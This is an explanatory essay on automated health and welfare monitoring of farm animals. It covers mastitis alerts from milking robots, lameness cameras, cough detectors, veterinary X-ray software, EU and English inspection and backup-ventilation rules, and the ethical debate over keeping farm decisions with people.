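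The results also provide very little evidence about dangerous infections, because only three of the 239 cows had severe mastitis, with signs such as fever or loss of appetite, while 212 had nothing worse than abnormal milk. A severely ill cow may be too weak to walk to the robot, and then the milk sensors have nothing to measure. The analysis left out 37 cows that the robots hadn't milked for more than 24 hours. A list of cows overdue for milking may be a better alarm for the sickest animals than any mastitis sensor.

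Some of the false alerts were probably responses to real infections. All four robots were more likely to flag a healthy-looking cow if her last two monthly milk tests had shown a high cell count, a sign of mastitis without visible symptoms. But a farmer who examines her finds normal milk and nothing to act on.

Timing also affects which alerts count as false. The German study of 102 alerts by Pries and colleagues used a capsule in the cow's stomach that measured temperature and movement. Forty cows had clinical mastitis: 21 had it on the day of the alert, and 19 developed it over the next four days. A farmer who examined each cow once, on the day of the alert, would have found mastitis in about one in five. When planning the study, the researchers expected 80% of alerts to be correct. The actual share ranged from 0% to 100% between farms, although some farms had as few as three alerts.

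Four days is a fairly short window. Hogeveen, Kamphuis and colleagues (2010) found in *Sensors and Clinical Mastitis* that earlier studies had used windows of up to 17 days. A longer window improves a detector's measured performance, but the farmer still sees a healthy cow on the day of the alert.

False alerts can also lead to needless treatment. Farms in Pries and colleagues' study gave drugs to 39 of the 62 cows that never showed clinical mastitis. Most received only anti-inflammatory drugs, but seven received antibiotics. Treatment may have prevented mastitis in some of these cows, but the researchers say that nobody should treat a cow on the basis of an alert alone.

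### The ISO target

The international standard for milking robots, ISO 20966, has an annex on detecting abnormal milk. Papers differ on its target for minimum sensitivity. Bausewein and colleagues give 70%, Hogeveen and colleagues give 80%, and *In-Line Detection of Clinical Mastitis by Identifying Clots in Milk* gives 90%. All three give a specificity of 99%, which none of the Bavarian robots came close to.

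The University of Wisconsin's *ISO Standards Introduction* (2021) lists the annex as "informative", ISO's term for guidance rather than a requirement. ISO last reviewed the standard in 2023 and left it unchanged, according to its *Automatic milking installations* (2007). ISO's *Tractors and machinery for agriculture and forestry* says a working group has drafted a new standard that would cover both robots and ordinary milking machines.

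Detectors in research papers have rarely done better. Hogeveen and colleagues reviewed 16 papers and found no detector that met their criteria, which included 80% sensitivity, 99% specificity and a time window of no more than 48 hours. *Application of precision livestock farming* reviewed 49 articles in 2026, in which sensitivity ranged from 26% to 98% and specificity from 40% to 99.8%.

### A day's alerts in a herd of 200

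A detector with 99% specificity can still produce many false alarms, because a milking robot tests every cow several times a day. A herd of 200 cows has about 500 milkings a day. Suppose one of these is from an infected cow, and the detector has a sensitivity of 80%. The farmer then gets an average of 0.8 correct alerts a day and about 5 false ones (0.01 × 499), so roughly one alert in seven is correct.

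One infected milking in 500 may be an overestimate. Hogeveen and colleagues put the rate at about 4 in 10,000, or one every five days in this herd.

| Infected milkings | Specificity | Correct alerts per day | False alerts per day | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 99% | 0.8 | 5 | 14% |
| One a day | 95% | 0.8 | 25 | 3% |
| One every five days | 99% | 0.16 | 5 | 3% |
| One every five days | 95% | 0.16 | 25 | 0.6% |

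At the lower rate, even a detector that meets the ISO target gives about 31 false alerts for every correct one.

This rate is lower than the 3.4% of cows found ill in the Bavarian study, probably because it covers only new infections. Four in 10,000 milkings comes to about 73 cases a year in this herd, which is a plausible number of new infections. The Bavarian technicians counted every cow with abnormal milk on the day they visited, including those that had been ill for some time. Farmers most need alerts for new cases.

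Making the detector more sensitive would hardly reduce the share of false alerts. With one infected milking a day and 99% specificity, catching every case would raise the share of alerts that are correct from 14% to 17%. Halving the false alerts instead would raise it to 24%. Adding a second kind of measurement can help more. Hogeveen, Kamphuis and colleagues, in *Sensors and Milk Quality*, describe a test in which 13% of alerts were correct when based on cell counts alone. Adding conductivity raised this to 33%, with sensitivity at about 80%.

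The same paper suggests that a robot that diverts milk by itself may need a false alert rate below 5 per 1,000 milkings, which is half the rate the ISO target allows. Each false diversion wastes good milk, while a false alert on a list only makes the farmer walk across the barn.

The cutoff could also depend on how ill the cow is. Mastitis researchers have proposed that sensors detect more than 95% of severe cases within 12 hours. For milder cases, which often clear up without treatment, they would accept 80% sensitivity and a delay of about a week, but want specificity above 99.5%. Separate targets make more sense than one for every infection. But the Bavarian robots' alert lists didn't distinguish mild cases from severe ones, and nobody has shown that a commercial sensor can meet the target for severe mastitis.

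### What farmers do with the alerts

Dutch researchers followed farmers on seven farms for three weeks to see how they responded to mastitis alerts. The farmers checked only 3% of the alerts. They chose well, since 67% of the cows they checked had mastitis, but they missed 74% of the cases the system had flagged.

At these rates, the farmers would have checked 30 out of 1,000 alerts and found 20 sick cows. If those 20 were 26% of the cases behind the alerts, there were about 77 cases in all, and the farmers would have missed 57. This is a rough estimate because it treats each alert as a separate case. Fewer than one alert in ten was correct, so it was sensible for farmers to ignore most of them, but doing so left most of the sick cows without attention.

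This arrangement formally has a human in the loop, because the farmer must examine a cow before she is treated, but the farmer made most of the decisions by leaving alerts unopened. A manufacturer that tests only the sensor will report a sensitivity several times higher than the sensor and farmer achieve together.

Farmers who use these systems seem to prefer missing some cases to getting more false alerts. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to accept missed cases, and *AI for One Welfare* (2025) warns that systems may overlook real problems to keep alarms manageable. It also warns that owners may rely so heavily on monitoring that they spend less time looking at their animals.

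Some stock-workers don't have time to respond to alerts. Baxter, Reeves and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical concerns of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications in livestock farming*, report that during trials of cameras on pig farms, one worker said, "I'm paid to watch the animals, not this [camera]". Others said they couldn't act on the information and still finish their regular work. A farm that buys a monitoring system therefore has to decide who will respond to the alerts and which other jobs that person can drop.

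### Lameness on camera

Lameness is a better target for automatic monitoring than mastitis because it is common and farmers often overlook it. Whay and colleagues visited 53 English dairy farms for a study published in 2003 and found that 22% of the cows were lame, while the farmers had estimated 6%.

CattleEye is a commercial system that films cows from above as they walk past and scores how they move. In 2023 Anagnostopoulos and colleagues compared it with two veterinarians on three farms. Its scores agreed with each veterinarian's about as well as the two veterinarians' scores agreed with each other. Measured against painful foot lesions found during hoof trimming, CattleEye had a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 81%, compared with 29% and 89% for one of the veterinarians.

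Suppose 60 of 200 cows have painful lesions. The camera would flag 31 of them and 27 of the other 140 cows, while the veterinarian would flag 17 of the cows with painful lesions and 15 of the others. Slightly more than half of the alerts would be right in both cases, but the camera would find almost twice as many cows in pain. The camera's specificity of 81% is tolerable here because so many cows have painful lesions, but it would be too low to be useful for detecting new cases of mastitis, which are rarer.

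The lesions matter to the comparison because people are unreliable judges of lameness. *AI for One Welfare* notes that observers often disagree about it, and that the same observer may score an animal differently on another day. Software that learns from these scores also learns the observers' mistakes, and testing it against the same observers' scores won't reveal them. Lesions are a more objective measure, although some cows with a lesion walk normally.

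Cameras also have practical problems with poor lighting, animals that block the view and telling one animal from another, according to Neethirajan (2023) in *Artificial Intelligence and Sensor Innovations*. If the camera assigns a limp to the wrong cow, the farmer examines a healthy animal and the lame one stays in the herd.

### Listening for coughs

Microphones can detect respiratory illness in pigs and calves without anyone touching the animals. In 2016 Vandermeulen and colleagues tested a cough detector in a calf house against 445 minutes of recordings in which people had labelled the coughs. The detector had a sensitivity of 50.3% and a specificity of 99.2%, and 87.5% of the sounds it classified as coughs were coughs.

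These figures are for individual coughs, and a detector that misses half of them can still catch a sick calf, because sick calves cough repeatedly. If the detector has a 50% chance of catching each cough and the misses are independent, it has only about a 3% chance of missing five in a row (0.5 to the power of 5). The misses may not be independent, since a calf lying far from the microphone could be hard to hear every time.

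Detecting illness from coughs is harder than counting coughs, because dust and ammonia also make calves cough. The software has to look for a rise above the barn's usual level. A microphone covers a whole group, so an alert doesn't identify the sick animal, and a farmer who can't find it may be tempted to medicate the entire pen. Someone still has to examine the animals with a thermometer, and the alert is most useful for deciding which pen to visit first.

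### Few sensors have independent tests

Baxter and colleagues cite a 2021 review that found only 5% of commercial sensor systems for pigs had been externally validated. Stygar and colleagues put the share at 14% that same year for sensors that could help assess the welfare of dairy cows. Both reviews are five years old, and more tests have appeared since. A farmer who buys an untested sensor must rely on the manufacturer's claims about how many sick animals it will miss, though the sensor may still work well.

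A test on the developer's own farm is a poor substitute for one on an ordinary working farm. Hogeveen and colleagues found that most mastitis studies used a single herd, often a research herd with better data than an ordinary farm could supply, and one study had only 13 cases of mastitis. Some researchers had also removed doubtful cases and incomplete records before testing their software, although doubtful cases are common on working farms and sensors there often miss readings.

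Differences between animals and barns can cause monitoring errors. The colour of milk depends on its fat, which varies with breed and feed, so a colour sensor set up for one herd may misread another herd's milk. A collar designed for dairy cows may be too heavy for a sheep and change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Movement that is normal in deep straw may look like lameness on a slippery floor.

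General-purpose models have similar trouble. *AI for One Welfare* describes a small test in which GPT-4o judged whether parts of a cow were clean or dirty. With the best image preparation, it was right 71% of the time for hind legs but only 52% for udders, which is about chance. It called too many animals dirty, possibly because it mistook brown markings for dirt. A developer who tested only black-and-white cows wouldn't discover such a mistake. GPT-4o is an old model and the test used only eight images of each body part, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

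A farm can test a new system by running it alongside the usual checks for a few weeks. Someone would also have to examine cows without alerts, because the alerts alone can't show how many sick cows the system misses.

### Animal X-rays and approval before sale

Veterinary practices can buy software that reads X-rays of dogs and cats, and many have no radiologist to compare it with. In 2025 Ndiaye and colleagues gave 50 sets of X-rays to one such product, SignalRAY, and to 11 veterinary radiologists. The software was as accurate as the most accurate radiologist. It raised fewer false alarms than the radiologists (higher specificity) but missed more abnormalities (lower sensitivity). As in breast screening, the accuracy score makes software like this look better than it is, because most of the findings it checks for are absent in any one animal.

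In 2020, Boissady and colleagues reported that their software, which looked for 15 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays of dogs and cats, had an error rate of 10.7%. Veterinarians working alone had an error rate of 16.8%, and they did no better with the software's help, at 17.2%. Studies of doctors found the same pattern when doctors' checks made an accurate AI's answers worse. One study of X-rays isn't enough to justify removing the veterinarian, who also knows why the animal came in and can examine it again.

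Neither product needed approval before sale in the United States, because the FDA doesn't require it for devices used only on animals, although it can act against products that are unsafe or misleadingly labelled. EU device law doesn't cover veterinary software. European food law requires each cow's milk to be checked for abnormalities at every milking, by a person or an equivalent method. That rule exists to keep bad milk out of the food supply, and a robot could satisfy it by diverting the milk without anyone treating the cow.

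Baxter and colleagues want farm technology, especially wearable sensors, to meet quality standards similar to those for human devices. Full approval for every collar and camera might be too expensive for the small companies that make many of them. These companies already fail often, leaving farmers with equipment that nobody can repair. A cheaper rule would require manufacturers to publish their sensitivity and specificity from farms they didn't choose, along with the breeds, the housing and the definition of illness used in the test. Farmers could then work out how many alerts to expect before buying the system.

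## Daily inspection, backup systems and the ethics of automated animal care

The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 98/58/EC* (1998) sets an oversight threshold that farmers can't change in their software. It requires an inspection at least once a day for animals whose welfare "depends on frequent human attention", which probably covers most animals in barns. Others, such as sheep on a hillside, need inspections often enough to avoid any suffering. A milking robot's cutoff depends on how ill a cow seems, but the directive requires her daily inspection even if every sensor rates her as healthy.

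The Directive remains in force. UNEP's *Council Directive 98/58/EC* lists it as unrepealed, and EU Monitor's *Richtlijn 1998/58* describes the changes from a 2017 regulation as minor and technical. England's version, *The Welfare of Farmed Animals (England) Regulations 2007*, is stricter on several points:

| | EU Directive | English regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Animals that depend on frequent human attention | Inspection at least once a day | Thorough inspection at least once a day |
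| Automatic equipment essential to their health | Check at least once a day | Check at least once a day |
| Barns that depend on artificial ventilation | Backup system and alarm | Backup system, and an alarm that works in a power cut |
| Alarm tests | "Regularly" | At least every seven days |
| Access to feed | At intervals that suit the animals | The same, and at least daily unless a vet directs otherwise |

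Under both, a farmer who finds a defect in essential equipment must repair it immediately or protect the animals some other way until it is fixed.

The Directive doesn't apply to invertebrates, and its inspection rule leaves out fish. It therefore wouldn't require anyone to inspect the insects in the X1, a shipping-container farm from the British start-up Better Origin that Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch describe in *The dangers of AI farming*. The owner adds food waste, AI controls the insects' feeding and growth and handles their killing, and engineers fix problems remotely.

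### Whether a camera can carry out the inspection

The Directive states that animals "shall be inspected" but doesn't specify who or what must inspect them. Other rules suggest that it should be a person. Both texts require enough competent staff, and enough light for a thorough inspection at any time. Separate EU rules for calves and laying hens assign inspection to the owner or the person responsible for the animals, and require it twice a day for housed calves. Buller and colleagues also interpret the European rules as placing the duty on farmers and stock-workers. On that reading, a software scan of video that finds no problems doesn't count as an inspection, because nobody responsible for the animals has looked at them.

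It is harder to say whether a farmer who watches live video from the kitchen has inspected the animals. The responsible person is looking, and may even see behaviour that stops when somebody walks into the barn. But English law requires a thorough inspection, and a ceiling camera won't show a wound on a cow's belly. Neither text settles the question, so a farmer who stopped walking through the barn each day would be taking a legal risk.

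A company might also argue that animals in a highly automated barn no longer depend on frequent human attention, and so fall under the looser rule. This argument seems weak, because the machines that feed the animals and ventilate the barn also need a daily check. If a farm relies on a camera to find sick animals, the camera could count as essential equipment too, and somebody would have to check it every day.

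The daily rule guarantees less than it appears to. An hour's walk through a barn allows 18 seconds for each of 200 cows, but only about a tenth of a second for each of 30,000 chickens. Nobody can examine individual chickens at that rate, so the inspector checks the flock as a whole. An animal that falls ill just after the walk may wait almost 24 hours for the next one.

The EU's AI Act doesn't fill these gaps. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, policing and emergency triage, but not the monitoring or care of farm animals, so a barn controller doesn't fall under Article 14's oversight duties just because animals depend on it. An EU working group proposed in 2019 that AI systems should take account of "other living beings", but Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch consider this too broad to limit anything a farm might do.

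New animal welfare law could be more specific, but it is late. In 2020 the European Commission promised to revise its welfare rules by the end of 2023. It missed that deadline for the farm rules and was still consulting the public about them in 2025. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch write that progress towards an EU ban on cages seems to have stalled under industry lobbying.

### Minutes without ventilation

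A daily inspection does not protect against a ventilation failure. In a closed barn that holds 7,000 cubic metres of air, 30,000 chickens close to slaughter weight would produce 300 kilowatts of heat if each bird warmed the air with 10 watts. Warming that much air by 1°C takes about 8,400 kilojoules, so the temperature would rise by about 2°C a minute (300 × 60 / 8,400).

This is a rough calculation, and a real barn would warm more slowly because the walls and floor absorb heat and some air leaks out. But the air also becomes more humid, and chickens cool themselves by panting, which works badly in humid air. On a hot day the farmer could have only minutes to respond.

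Like an implanted heart device, the backup has to start without waiting for a person's approval. The alarm alerts someone if the backup fails to start, and the interval between alarm tests matters. If an alarm breaks once a year at a random moment and stays broken until the next test, weekly tests leave the barn without a working alarm for about 1% of the year. Monthly tests, which might satisfy the Directive's requirement to test "regularly", leave it without one for about 4%.

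Neither text specifies how quickly a person must arrive. Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa (2022), in *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare*, worry about large automated farms with too few staff and no adequate backup plan. They cite Danish research that identified technology breakdowns as a risk factor for the neglect of pigs and cattle. Their advice is mostly practical: emergency generators, alarms that signal a loss of power or internet connection, and suppliers who answer the phone at any hour. An alarm sent over the internet will not reach the farmer if the power cut has also shut down the farm's router.

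### What animals want

Inspections and alarms can keep animals alive, but those animals may still have poor lives. Dawkins (2021), in *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?*, defines good welfare as the animal being healthy and having what it wants. This definition is attractive partly because researchers can turn both parts into something a computer can recognise.

An animal's health is easier to assess than what it wants. To find out what animals want, researchers offer them a choice or make them work for a reward. Broilers, which are chickens raised for meat, spend more time on platforms than on bar perches. Cows will push open a heavy gate to reach a rotating brush that grooms them.

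Researchers look for signs that distinguish animals that have what they want from those that don't. Chicks give loud, high calls when they are cold, hungry or alone, and soft twitters when they are warm and with other chicks, so researchers can use a microphone to tell the two states apart. Many other signs are ambiguous. A cow's eyes cool both when a handler confines her to trim her hooves and when she gets food she especially likes. Stress hormones rise both in an animal that wants to escape and in one that has found a mate.

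Dawkins's approach is better than guessing, and it avoids assuming that everything natural is good for animals, since being chased by a predator is also natural. But a choice test can only rank the options an animal is given, so a cow that prefers one kind of indoor bedding to another may still prefer a field to both.

### When output passes for welfare

The main ethical risk is that farms will measure productivity and treat it as a measure of welfare. For example, a program might adjust the light, feed and temperature in a chicken barn to maximise weight gain, then report weight gain as its welfare score. A lame bird that sits beside the feeder all day could score well. The mistake is easy to miss because productivity and welfare often go together. A cow with mastitis gives less milk, so a program that tracks only milk yield will find some sick cows.

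Farmers have mostly bought technology that raises output or saves work. Tuyttens and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of Italian farms in which 48.6% had automatic detection of oestrus, the period when a cow can conceive, but only 0.2% had automatic monitoring for lameness. An earlier count found at least 11 commercial motion sensors for oestrus and two for lameness. These figures are old, and lameness cameras have improved since. They also don't prove that farmers are indifferent to lame cows, since few may have bought lameness monitors because good ones weren't available.

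Research also emphasises efficiency. Buller and colleagues found that 35 of the 121 papers at a 2019 European conference on livestock monitoring technology were about efficiency gains. They warn that health and productivity could come to define welfare just because sensors produce so much data about them, while an animal's mental state and its freedom to behave naturally go unmeasured.

Software that compares each animal with the herd's average can hide poor welfare. If a third of the herd walks badly, the average includes those animals. Tuyttens and colleagues add that judging welfare by physical health favours closed, tightly controlled housing, where injuries are easier to prevent, over systems that give animals more freedom.

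### What could go wrong, and who should prevent it

Tuyttens and colleagues sort their twelve threats into four groups:

| Source of the harm | Threats |
|---|---|
| The equipment | Breakdowns, harmful hardware, wrong predictions, measurements that miss what matters |
| The farmer | Too much or too little reliance on the technology, less time with animals, lost skills |
| Changes to the farm | Housing designed around the sensors, more industrial farming |
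| Attitudes to animals | Stronger prejudice against other species, treating animals more as tools, eating more of them |

The evidence is strongest for the first group. Researchers who fitted chickens with tracking tags had to redesign the harness because it changed the birds' behaviour and later injured them. The new design solved those problems but attracted red mites, so the birds needed frequent treatment. In the Netherlands, several dairy herds began to avoid part of their barn for no obvious reason, and spent less time lying down, eating and drinking. A study comparing affected and unaffected farms linked the problem to milking robots, recently built barns, and investigations of stray voltage. The problem was more common on high-tech farms, but that doesn't show that the robots caused it.

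Tuyttens and colleagues acknowledge that the threats in the last group are much more speculative. If a farmer came to respect animals less, the change would be hard to measure and even harder to attribute to the use of cameras.

Schillings, Bennett and Rose (2021), in *Animal welfare and other ethical implications of Precision Livestock Farming technology*, report concerns from a November 2020 workshop with more than 70 participants, including farmers, welfare experts, policymakers and industry staff. Some participants feared that farms would change to suit the technology. Cameras may need brighter light for more hours a day, and they work better in a pen with nothing to block the view. To get more accurate data about its chickens' welfare, a farm could remove the straw bales they like to perch on. The workshop didn't test how common these concerns are, but a farm can easily check for this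 one before it installs anything.

In 2025 *AI for One Welfare* proposed that animal welfare scientists help develop assessment software from the start, which they have rarely done. They would choose what to measure, help assemble reliable training examples, and test whether using the software improves animals' lives. Without them, commercial developers might spread measures that have little to do with welfare and withhold the data from farmers and the authorities. The paper also warns that development led only by animal protection groups could produce untested measures of emotion, or expensive products that don't suit a working farm.

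Scientists can improve measurements of animal welfare, but they can't settle how much each one should count. People may disagree about whether a hen with a broken bone in a free-range flock is better off than a healthy hen in a cage. Anyone who combines injuries, hunger and freedom into a single score has to take a side. LLMs already differ in how they weigh animals' interests, so two farmers who ask two chatbots the same question could get advice based on different ethics. *The shape of welfare* (2024) suggests using farm data to inform public debate about these values. That would work better if farms published each measure separately, because a single score hides the disagreement.

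### Better care or more animals

The best argument for automated monitoring is that people already monitor farm animals poorly. *AI can help animal advocacy* points out that one worker on an industrial farm is often responsible for thousands of animals, so even a skilled worker can't observe them properly. Buller and colleagues argue that periodic human observation is no longer enough, because lameness and other problems remain common. Sensors can also monitor animals at night and without disturbing them.

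Farmers may have a financial reason to act on what the sensors detect. Dawkins gives the example of a farm that produces 3 million broilers a year. Reducing mortality by one percentage point there would save 30,000 birds and the money the farmer would have lost on them.

Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch accept that monitoring could improve the lives of caged animals, but think it could lower average welfare across all farmed animals. Workers now climb stacks of cages in ammonia-filled air to look for sick and dead birds. AI would remove much of that work, so cage farms would benefit more than free-range farms and could take a larger share of the market. Suppose caged birds have a welfare score of 3 out of 10, free-range birds score 8, and each system holds half the birds. The average is 5.5. If AI raises the score for caged birds to 4, but 80% of birds now live in cages, the average falls to 4.8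 even though welfare has not fallen in either system.

The number of animals may also rise. Suppose 5% of a company's 100,000 chickens suffer from untreated illness, and monitoring cuts this to 4%. If lower costs lead the company to keep 130,000 chickens, the number with untreated illness rises from 5,000 to 5,200. Brown (2024) argues for restricting the technology in *Animal advocates should campaign to restrict AI precision livestock farming*.

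Both examples use invented numbers, and the outcome depends on how much farms expand and how well they treat the illness they find. Dawkins thinks an ethical verdict has to wait until more commercial farms use the technology. The evidence does require that wait, but a company that has built barns for one worker per 100,000 birds is unlikely to rebuild them if the verdict is bad. Limits on crowding can be set before that verdict. The EU has some, but the United States has no federal limit on how many animals a farm may keep in a given space. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch propose that farms never use advances in AI to justify higher limits or a shift towards cages.

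Less contact with people might also matter in itself. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch think that caring for an animal is a relationship a machine can only imitate, though they concede that a utilitarian would care only about the results. Farmers' experience is mixed. Some Norwegian sheep farmers told Baxter and colleagues that tracking collars brought them closer to their flocks. The researchers were less convinced, because these farmers mostly described people watching sheep and paid little attention to what the sheep got out of the relationship.

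### Decisions for people only

Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch make the broadest proposal for keeping decisions with people. They want farmers to keep control of every decision they now control. Baxter and colleagues want AI to support farmers without replacing traditional ways of raising animals. *AI for One Welfare* favours advice systems with a human in the loop, but notes that AI may one day run some barns with no people present. None of these sources lists actions that software must never take.

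Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch's rule would cover a decision to treat a sick cow, but it protects the farmer's authority more than the cow. A farmer would keep the right to ignore lameness because treatment costs too much. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch therefore add that companies should publish the problems their systems detect, be accountable for those they don't investigate or treat, and never reduce a detector's sensitivity to avoid false alarms.

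Without the ban on reducing sensitivity, an egg company could set its software to notice only the worst fractures and still advertise that AI checks its hens for broken bones. But the Dutch dairy farmers who checked 3% of their mastitis alerts already had far too many false ones, and a ban would stop them from changing the setting that causes the problem. A minimum sensitivity for each serious condition, tested on working farms, would prevent the abuse and still let farmers adjust a detector that produces more alerts than they can check.

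Withholding feed is the only one of these actions that English law already reserves for a particular person. Animals must have access to feed at least once a day unless a vet directs otherwise, so the decision to withhold it for longer can't be left to software. Animals may still go unfed by accident. An electronic feeder that identifies each sow by her ear tag may not feed a sow that has lost hers, and stronger animals can keep a timid one away from the feeder. The farmer needs an alert for any animal that hasn't eaten, whether or not the system was set to feed it.

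Requiring a human decision seems easiest to defend when the action is killing an animal, because nobody can reverse it and a person can check that the software has picked out the right animal. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch's rule would leave this decision with farmers where they make it now, but wouldn't return it to them where a system like the X1 already makes it. A chicken with a broken leg shouldn't have to lie in pain until the morning inspection just because only a person may decide to kill it. A farm that reserves this decision for people therefore needs someone on call at night, who could also respond to the ventilation alarm.
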